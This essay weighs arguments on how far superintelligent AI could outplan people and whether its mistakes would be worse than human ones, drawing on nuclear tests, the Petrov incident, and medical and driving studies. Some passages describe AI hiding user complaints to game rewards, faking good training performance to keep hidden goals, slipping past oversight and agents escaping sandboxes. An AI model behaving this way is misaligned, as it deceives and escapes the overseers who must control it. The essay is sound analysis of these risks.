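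The table also contains some evidence against diminishing returns. Chief executives' average score rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and larger companies presumably require more complicated long-term decisions. The test couldn't have shown an average of three standard deviations, because the army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

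The data provide little evidence about minds far outside the human range, because they compare people who all read at roughly the same speed and hold roughly the same number of ideas in mind. A machine that could consider all of a company's records at once would differ from every man in the sample. The benefit might be large, or close to nothing if the future is too uncertain for the records to help. Barak accepted in the discussion that the scores can't rule out a jump in performance far above the human level, though he saw no evidence of one. Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

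### Steering what nobody can predict

Even if nobody can predict the distant future well, a planner may be able to influence it. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, in which tiny differences in the ball's path grow until no player, human or artificial, can predict where it will go. A player could still do better with faster reactions, or by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where it behaves most erratically. A reply under the forum post *You can't predict a game of pinball* makes a similar point about hurricanes. It might be better to steer a hurricane once it exists, or make sure nobody is in its path if steering proves impossible, than to try to predict it months ahead and disrupt the warm air that would form it.

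Steering a storm or clearing its path doesn't require forecasting it months ahead. People already manage without long forecasts in similar ways. For example, a company that can't predict next year's demand can keep spare cash and rent its warehouses instead of buying them. But steering requires frequent observation and quick correction, and machines are likely to be good at both. An AI might therefore outmanoeuvre people over several years without ever planning that far ahead.

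Another reply was that advantages in money and technology accumulate, at least while there is room for growth. In many chaotic systems, by contrast, the effects of a small change soon become impossible to trace. Suppose two companies start out equal, but better judgement lets one grow by 12 per cent a year while the other grows by 10. After 20 years, the first is about 43 per cent larger. A planner can also aim to acquire money, computing power and allies without knowing what it will need them for.

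Barak replied that we can separate the predictable part of the future from the chaotic part, and that simple rules capture the predictable part best while the rest is noise in the long run. "Save more than you spend" is a simple rule, and people can follow it as well as machines can. But companies that all know the rule still grow at very different rates, so some of the difference must come from luck or from how well they carry it out. Barak and Edelman's argument works only if better judgement contributes very little to that difference.

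### Training for distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planners are hard to train. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system try out actions and strengthen the tendencies that led to a reward. If the reward comes only after many steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, the system seldom reaches the reward and so has little to learn from. If the chance of a dead end at each step is d, the chance of getting through H steps is

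(1 − d)^H

When d is 1 per cent, the system reaches a reward 100 steps away 37 per cent of the time, but reaches one 1,000 steps away only about once in 23,000 attempts. AlphaZero could cope because chess allows few moves in each position and because the program could go back to a position and try something else, which a company can't do once it has driven away its best customers.

Training on long tasks has gone much better since 2022 than this calculation might suggest. Developers now routinely reward models for reaching a correct final answer after thousands of words of reasoning, or for writing a program that passes its tests. The AI that translated 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks must have completed far more than 1,000 steps.

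The formula is correct, but d isn't fixed. Models first trained on a vast amount of text make fewer fatal errors, and they can often notice an error and undo it. If a system escapes from nine dead ends out of ten, d falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it reaches the reward 1,000 steps away 37 per cent of the time. Software also shares some of chess's advantages, since a model can restore an earlier version and computers can check much of the work.

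A ten-year business strategy has none of these advantages. Nobody can rerun the decade, and people will still disagree at the end about whether the strategy or the economy caused the result. The training argument therefore no longer applies to most work that lasts days and that a computer can check, but it still applies to much of the planning that spans years. Even there, an AI might not need much direct practice, since no human chief executive has practised on hundreds of ten-year strategies either. Chief executives learn from shorter projects and from other people's experience, and a language model's training data covers far more companies than any of them has read about.

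### Long-term goals from short-term training

If developers train AI mainly on short-term objectives, it may never acquire long-term goals. Barak and Edelman expected most of an AI's ability to come from such training. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens, or fragments of words, in a year. An AI that trains on a trillion tokens takes in as much as a worker would in half a million years. (They write five million years, but their own figures give half a million.) The AI would later learn little on the job by comparison.

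Barak and Edelman conclude that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it is somehow connected with the short-term objective. They illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict one token at a time. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score over a long text could therefore make a few bad predictions at the start and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

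In the discussion under the version that Barak and Edelman posted on the forum, critics described two ways an AI might still come to care about long-term outcomes. In the first, an AI writes software and gets a reward if users seem satisfied in the first hour, so it learns to hide complaints. Months later the company discovers the trick and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to interfere with complaints, or it may learn only to avoid interference that somebody will discover months later. In the latter case, the company has accidentally taught it to care about what happens months later.

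The second route is more speculative. An AI that happened to acquire almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, so that its developers didn't change the goal. The developers then couldn't use its scores to tell it apart from an AI that only wanted to do the task.

Either route would give the AI a wrong aim, which matters especially to people who depend on AI tools. In the bank example, the program meant to repair flaws might leave one open for the intruder. A tool with no hidden goals can also fail its users, because it is hard to specify what counts as "preventing a break-in" for every system a bank owns. Edelman replied that the second hypothesis requires hidden goals to arise almost every time, not just now and then. This is right about the hypothesis, since a single powerful AI without such goals would refute it, but people would still need to know which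 of their tools was free of hidden goals.

### Limits that intelligence doesn't remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave machines much room to outperform people.

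Researchers can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts in some settings. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) extends the testing to strategy, with a tournament on business ventures whose outcomes nobody yet knew. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the prediction is correct.

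The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws on Narayanan and Kapoor to argue that additional reasoning ability soon brings diminishing returns, and that no amount of thought can remove some uncertainty. Real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could examine every possible outcome. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine. It is weaker as an argument that people can keep pace, because people can't examine every outcome either, and the best chess programs beat all human players without examining every possible game.

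Much of the uncertainty comes from other people. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the invasion of Ukraine in near isolation and depended on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that relied on human accomplices would have similar trouble. People also cheat automated systems when they can profit from it, as Uber and Lyft drivers have done by coordinating to trigger higher fares from the software that manages them. Elkus also expects people to have machines on their side that are comparably good at deception.

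Elkus doesn't claim that this refutes the fear of AI. Friction affects every planner, but some still win. An AI that could give most of the work to copies of itself would also need fewer informants and officers, although the copies might share its blind spots.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had put more emphasis on how fast AI was improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work, a distinction close to Barak and Edelman's division between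 short-term and long-term goals. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

Slow change in organisations would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself ensure that they won a contest with an AI. An AI that already had access to important systems wouldn't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise.

### Bottlenecks in research and in the world

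Barak and Edelman also doubted that an AI could improve itself without limit. Scaling laws relate an AI's performance to its data and computing power, so rewriting its code might soon stop helping. One critic objected that a scaling law describes a given set of methods, and that researchers keep finding better ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to measure whether such research could sustain an explosion. It estimates one ratio for returns to efficiency and another for returns to capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to be sustained. The central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, but both are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. Diminishing returns might therefore stop an explosion, but the evidence so far hardly favours either outcome.

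A smarter agent would also have to wait for the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models discovery as a series of tests. At each step the agent has many ideas it could try, of which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive idea is

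π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

In this model, a more intelligent agent has a higher β, and its advantage over another agent is the ratio of their values of π. If the smarter agent has a β of 0.9, the other has a β of 0.1, and half of all ideas are productive, the smarter agent makes progress 0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. If only one idea in a hundred is productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, however rare productive ideas become.

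In Luuk's simulations, the smarter of these two agents had an advantage that ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. The speed of experiments affected the total time more than intelligence did. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test was slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when tests were fast and digital. When Luuk made some steps wait for authorisation, the smarter agent's advantage in the digital case fell from 8.6 to 2.8, because it wasted so little time on bad ideas that waiting made up most of the time it still needed.

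The cap is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody knows the right values of β for people and a superintelligence. If the weaker agent's β is 0.009, the cap rises to 100, and Luuk's simulated advantage reached 55. The model also assumes that a test takes both agents the same time, but a cleverer scientist may think of a quicker experiment or learn more from each one.

The model shows how tools could help people keep pace. If AI advisers raised people's β from 0.1 to 0.45, an agent with a β of 0.9 could reach at most twice their speed, instead of nine times. Whether real tools help that much would have to be tested, but the advisers wouldn't need to be as good as the superintelligence to remove most of its lead.

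Luuk treats purely digital work as the main exception, because an agent can run tests there as fast as computers allow. The proposed remedy is to add slow physical steps, such as requiring a person to turn a key before a system can move a large sum of money. Luuk accepts that a capable AI with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. Such an attack might need no new science and few slow experiments. The key would also help only if the AI couldn't persuade the person to turn it.

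## The case that a superintelligence's mistakes would be worse than ours

Somebody might also turn that key for an AI that is honest but mistaken. Suppose an AI that manages a country's payments believes that moving a large sum will prevent a bank run. Its explanation convinces the person with the key, who approves the transfer, and the transfer causes the bank run it was meant to prevent.

Stauth's *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (2015) reports that Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought the biggest risk was that algorithms won't always work. Computers beat people at chess, Dietterich said, but they can still make a wrong move. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists AI system failures, malicious users and misaligned AI as ways dangerous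 capabilities could cause mass harm. The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) goes further and predicts that mistakes will become more dangerous after AI has far surpassed us.

### The incompetence gap

The essay's argument starts from the claim that knowing facts about a task is different from being able to do it, and that people learn to do things largely by failing at them. A surgeon who has read every textbook on heart valves still needs years of supervised practice. One critic objected that schools and books exist because knowledge reduces the number of failures each learner needs. The author agreed but replied that most theoretical knowledge began with somebody trying something and writing down what happened. A superintelligence attempting something radically new would have no such record to learn from.

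The critic suspected that existing records contain far more know-how than people have extracted, perhaps enough to do many things nobody has thought of. AI's recent mathematical proofs support this, since they needed no new experiments. But a mistaken attempt to cool the climate might do damage, unlike a mistake in a proof the AI is still working on.

Learning by failing is much more dangerous when some failures are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about a class of agents that learn from rewards. These agents are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from their current situation, in any environment a computer could model. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has rarely tested might be the best one. As a result, unless the environment offers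 nearly perfect rewards forever, any given event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

No real system has that guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict what would happen to a superintelligence. It does show that no agent could master every possible environment by trial and error and stay safe throughout. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. This result is useful for tasks people can do, but it doesn't guarantee better than human performance on tasks they can't.

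The essay's second step is that there is always a harder task. Its author calls the tasks a system can attempt but can't yet do reliably its "stretch zone". A schoolchild's stretch zone might include long division, and a superintelligence's might include physics that no person understands. As a system grows more capable, it makes its mistakes on more powerful tasks, which is why the author fears a fatal accident.

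Another critic pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, yet human errors like that don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with us. This is a good point about conflicts, where an AI may need only one success. If it has 100 independent plans, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one works. But when an AI looks after people, one failure may be enough to do harm. If it runs 100 independent projects that are each 95 per cent safe, the chance that at least one goes wrong is also 99.4 per cent.

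A system could practise in simulation first, as airline pilots do. The essay's third step is that such practice doesn't fully carry over to the real world. A simulator contains only what its builders knew or guessed, and they know least about tasks nobody has done before.

Finally, people will hand over tasks before the system can do them reliably. The essay calls this mismatch the incompetence gap. Improving the system doesn't necessarily close the gap, since people may respond by asking it to do more.

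This last step is a debatable prediction about people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that people tend to be more cautious when the stakes are higher, and that self-driving cars will probably be quite safe, perhaps even too safe, by the time they are common. Decision-makers also have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that could kill their own families. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

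On the other side, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* collects blunders by people who should have known better. In one, an alignment director at Meta connected an AI agent to a real email account and then couldn't stop it deleting messages. The paper also calls it plausible that a company would skip a safety technique because it raised costs by 2 per cent.

Cars may be a poor guide, because they crash often enough for engineers to learn from the crashes. People are likely to be least careful with a system that has never visibly failed. One reader of the 2025 essay predicted, and its author fully agreed, that developers would fix every failure they could foresee, leaving only the unforeseeable ones. Each year without a visible failure would then make people more confident.

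### Plans that overseers can't follow

Suppose an AI proposes to release a microbe that will break down the plastic in the oceans. The plan runs to 40,000 pages and relies on chemistry that no person has worked out. The overseer who must approve or reject the plan can't follow most of it, so a sound plan and a disastrous one would look much the same to them.

Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's plans have a serious flaw. If overseers approve every sound plan and catch nine out of ten flawed ones, only about one in 1,000 approved plans is flawed. If they catch none, one in 100 approved plans is flawed, the same as before the review. Their approval is then no evidence that a plan is safe, though it may still reassure everyone.

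Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability widens, especially when machines work at great scale and speed, so they would use AI to help oversee AI. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. The argument works only where it takes many bad actions to do unacceptable harm, a condition that "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". It does not hold in the microbe example, because releasing the microbe takes only one action.

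Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but this helps most when the check covers everything that matters. A computer can check a whole mathematical proof, but nobody can prove how a microbe will behave in every part of the ocean.

For honest mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest four remedies: make the AI more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, use "shields" that verify its actions are safe, and deploy it in stages. Staged deployment would catch many errors that overseers miss on paper. For example, developers could first try the microbe in a sealed tank. But a tank test won't reveal harm that appears only after ten years or in deep water, and they might be unable to reverse the first release into the sea. Keeping AI away from extreme stakes would avoid this problem if people were willing to do it.

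### Where the mistake can lie

The mistake may lie in the objective people wrote. King Midas made this mistake when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the same human mistake involving a machine.

Shah and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in training. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing while the AI learns a different goal that also fits all the training examples. A bug as simple as a reversed sign can cause the first. According to *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, one such bug at OpenAI led a model to produce the sexually explicit text that its raters marked lowest, and the team was asleep until training had finished.

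*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a newsletter essay, argues that AI's apparent incompetence shouldn't reassure us. If people mislabel thousands of photographs and then reward a program for giving the same labels, the program will look stupid even though it has learned what they rewarded.

The mistake may instead lie in the system's understanding of the world. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes a normally funny joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Greater intelligence would help if there were clues, such as the time of day or the user's earlier messages, but without any the AI would have to ask.

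The mistake may also be in the successor that the system builds. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suggests that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be much better at engineering than at long-term judgement. Developers can test a design quickly, but they would have to wait years to test judgement. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement. Such an AI might be able to build a more capable system but not foresee what it would do.

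Seth Herd objected that people learn wisdom mostly from other people's successes and failures, which an AI can also study. Lee answered that these stories are a biased sample, because people prefer to pass on those that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, and that a reader needs some judgement to learn from them. Lee conceded that an AI might make up for poor intuition by thinking longer and by being less overconfident than people with egos to protect.

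Mistakes in building a successor seem to me the most worrying of these, because one honest error can give a more capable system the wrong aim. People might not notice the error either. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes John Wentworth's argument that early AI could produce safety research that looks right but isn't, leading people to believe wrongly that they can handle a stronger system.

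### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

People have had to judge on paper whether something unprecedented would be catastrophic. American physicists working on the first nuclear weapons asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and if the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread across the planet. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on a physics forum, Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work "put the question really at rest".

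The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed values that exaggerated the danger. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than fusion could heat it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They were right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite.

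In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb that used a new solid fuel. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes as 1,000 times the power of the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute little, but it contributed most of the explosion's energy, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008).

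According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone. A later test in the same series, Castle Romeo, also ran out of control.

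Los Alamos scientists worked on both problems and knew the stakes each time, but they treated what they didn't know differently. In the atmosphere calculation, they gave the unknown quantities dangerous values, so any error was likely to be on the safe side. In the Bravo calculation, they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. A superintelligence could use the more cautious method too, but only for unknowns it had noticed. Two cases are far too few to show how often such calculations fail.

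Ord and colleagues explain why a very low estimate of risk deserves suspicion. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster X is really calculating it on the assumption that the argument is sound, which they call A. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is, the probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report.

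Such flaws are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. A safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had a significant flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had run for five years.

Suppose a superintelligence writes the report and its arguments are a hundred times more reliable, so that only one in 100,000 is flawed. If nothing else changes, the probability of disaster is about 11 in a billion. That is roughly 90 times lower than with the human report, but still 11 times the stated risk. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since several are unlikely to fail together. A thousand copies of one AI that approve the same argument may add very little, because they could all miss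 the same flaw.

### Five parts of expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. It depends on the number of decisions, how often they are wrong, how much harm an error does, whether errors happen together and how much of the damage people can undo. If the harm from separate errors simply adds up, then

expected harm = N · p · h · (1 − u)

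where N is the number of decisions, p the error rate, h the harm from one error and u the share of that harm that people can undo. Correlation, the tendency of errors to happen together, doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't change the average number of errors. It matters when errors make one another worse. If one power station fails, others can cover for it. If they all fail at once, engineers may not have the electricity they need to restart them.

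Suppose people make a million decisions and copies of one AI make another million. People get 1 per cent of theirs wrong, independently of one another, which is close to the rate of dosing errors in the hospital studies that Ord and colleagues review. The AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error, but if it makes one, every copy makes it too.

| | People | Copies of one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
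| Typical result | About 10,000 failures | No failures |
| Rare result | Slightly more or fewer | A million failures, once in 1,000 times |
| Average number of failures | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average of the number squared | About 100 million | 1 billion |

On average the AI causes a tenth as many failures. But if harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, its expected harm is about ten times greater.

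This answer depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. If harm grows in proportion to the number of failures raised to the power a, the AI and humans are equally safe when a is 1.5, and the AI is safer when a is lower. A million tax letters with the same wrong figure probably do no more than a million times the harm of one, but a million water pumps stopping together do much more than a million times the harm of one stopping.

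The assumption about correlation is even more important. Correlation runs from 0, when errors are independent, to 1, when all copies fail together. With harm still growing as the square, a correlation of about 0.1 between the AI's errors would make its expected harm equal to that of the independent people. With fully shared errors, the AI would need an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower than people's, to match them. But people aren't independent, since doctors read the same textbooks and banks copy one another's models. If human errors had a correlation of only 0.09, people would do as much expected harm as the AI in the table. The example therefore shows that a tenfold lower error rate isn't enough to establish that AI is better, though it doesn't show that AI is worse. To settle the comparison, researchers have to measure how correlated the errors are.

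Shared errors may also be easier to correct. Engineers can repair one fault in every copy at once, while retraining 10,000 people may take years. If engineers could undo 90 per cent of the AI's harm and none of the human harm, the two sides in the table would be equal. But because the AI works perfectly 999 times out of 1,000, people would have little practice at dealing with its failures, and they might already have sold the old pumps and dismissed the staff who knew how to run them.

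### Could a superintelligence simulate its way out of mistakes?

A reader of the 2025 essay accepted that early systems would make mistakes but expected them to "almost completely disappear" above some extreme level of intelligence, because a system that intelligent would build simulations before it acted. All atoms of one kind follow the same rules, so a simulation of millions of them needs only one set of parameters, and fairly little data is enough to estimate them. The system could use simulated atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, then use molecules to model cells, and continue up to people and the world.

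Some disasters that look like bad luck are failures of intelligence. A better designer might have noticed how much Castle Bravo's yield depended on lithium-7 and measured the relevant reaction in a laboratory first. Engineers already catch many errors in simulation, and physicists used calculation to settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which nobody could safely test.

But an error in the lowest-level model affects every model built on it. If a simulation leaves out how lithium-7 reacts, every run will give the same wrong yield. Shared parameters also save less data in the higher-level models, because people differ from one another in ways that lithium-7 atoms don't. Even with perfect rules, not knowing the present state of every cell and every person limits how far ahead anyone can calculate.

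The reply also has to account for the incompetence gap. Simulation might remove nearly all mistakes from today's tasks and still leave plenty in the harder tasks people request next. For mistakes to become rare, the system's reliability would have to grow faster than people's ambitions, or the system would have to refuse the harder tasks. The essay suggests it might refuse, because an AI that knew some of its own abilities could destroy it, in ways people didn't understand, might become reluctant to do what they asked.

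The reader accepts that simulation has one limit. A superintelligence couldn't simulate a smarter successor, because an accurate simulation of the successor would be the successor. The reader expects a wise system to recognise this, stop anyone from building a successor too early and study the danger for as long as it needs to, since a delay of 1,000 years is trivial in a universe that may last a trillion. A superintelligence might reason this way if it were free to choose, but a company whose rival is about to release a better model is unlikely to let it wait that long.

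## The case that a more capable system would do less harm than people

A company that rushes because of a rival is making a familiar human mistake. In March 1977, a KLM captain at Tenerife in the Canary Islands began his take-off in fog without clearance. His crew was close to its legal limit on working hours. His flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet was still on the runway, and the captain dismissed the question. It was, and the collision killed 583 people. The captain was one of the airline's chief instructors, so he knew the rules as well as anybody. A machine with the same knowledge, but no limit on its hours or rank to defend, would probably have waited.

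People who expect AI to do less harm than humans point to lives it has already saved. One of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) credits automatic emergency braking, now mandatory in European cars, with a 40 per cent fall in frontal collisions. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, reduces the debate to whether the world is better off with more intelligence or less.

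LeCun also blames people when AI does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sealed environments that should have held them "leaky and horribly designed", and such incidents "totally preventable". Even if he is right about the blame, the incident is weak support for the case. The argument starts from human carelessness, and an AI that is safe only when people contain it properly will do harm whenever they are careless.

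### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, had reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and it soon reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, had minutes to decide what to do.

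Petrov was sure that if he reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to an account in the National Security Archive. He judged the alarm false because the system was new and he thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles. He later spoke of a funny feeling in his gut as well. He waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, as RFE/RL reports. Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

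Petrov caught an error that Oko couldn't because he knew something about how wars start, while Oko had only its sensor data. That is a good reason not to leave such decisions to a system like Oko, but a weaker reason to distrust a far more capable system, which could reason as Petrov did. Suppose false alarms come on one night in 1,000 and attacks on one night in 100,000. Even if the satellites never miss an attack, an alarm is 100 times as likely to be false as real. If only one attack in 20 would start with as few missiles as Oko reported, while false alarms usually show only a few, the odds against a real attack rise to about 2,000 to one.

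One officer's good judgement also doesn't show that people are reliable safeguards. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 three weeks earlier. They mistook the passenger jet for a spy plane, and all 269 people on board died. People in the same air-defence forces made both decisions.

It is also unclear how close the world came to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nuclear retaliation required confirmation from several sources, according to an article that RallyPoint reposted. If that rule was in force and people followed it, the lack of radar evidence might have stopped a launch even if Petrov had believed the satellites. The United States also had false alarms, and radar and satellite reports exposed the error. Much of the protection in both countries came from a second source of evidence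 that didn't share the first one's fault. An overseer who has to approve a plan too complicated to follow may have no such source.

### Would a brilliant machine make stupid mistakes?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the frightening stories about machine mistakes refute themselves. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, discusses an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. Pinker replies that such stories rest on two premises:

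1. People are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.
2. The AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

Pinker finds both scenarios absurd. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out what a speaker means. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), he stood by his view that most such scenarios are "preposterous".

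His reply to the second premise has held up well, because current language models rarely take an ordinary request as literally as the AI at the dam does. His reply to the first is less convincing, because the people who would test the AI are the same tired and hurried people whose failings are supposed to make AI the safer choice.

Pinker's theory of intelligence also weakens his argument. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems, and in 2018 he called existing AI systems idiot savants. If he is right, a machine could be superb at chemistry and hopeless at guessing what a town council wants. The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) disputes this theory in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He points out that the AIs that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, and that studies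 of rats, primates and birds find similar links between mental abilities. Alexander is arguing that AI is dangerous, but this point would help Pinker's argument. If abilities do improve together, an AI clever enough to rewire brains would probably also know that nobody wanted the town flooded.

Greater capability may not always mean fewer mistakes, however. LeCun says that language models can seem amazingly smart and then "totally stupid" when a question falls outside their training. He expects this to change because he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

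### Scans, diagnoses and driving

Researchers have compared error rates directly in several kinds of work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports one of the strongest comparisons, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and the AI did not increase false alarms.

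The improvement is real, but most of the rise in the detection rate came from finding extra cancers. Missed cancers, meaning those that doctors diagnosed between screenings, were only 12 per cent less common with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Suppose the group without AI had 1,000 cancers, of which screening found 738 and missed 262. An equally large group screened with AI would have had about 231 missed cancers. Since those made up 19.5 per cent of its total, screening must have found about 950, or 29 per cent more. Some of the extra cancers were probably dangerous tumours caught early, but others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial is evidence for people aided by AI more than for AI on its own.

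*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system on its own. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | Physicians correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 36% | 83% |
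| More typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the very hard cases, so the AI's lead wasn't just a result of their working from memory. But general physicians would normally send such patients to a specialist. A simulated patient also can't get worse while someone waits for a test result. And the percentages count every wrong answer equally, although missing a heart attack does far more harm than missing a rash, so an AI that made a third as many errors could still do more damage if its errors were more serious.

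Driving offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel. It compares the taxis with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99). The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the taxis' crash data from reports that companies must file with the American road-safety regulator.

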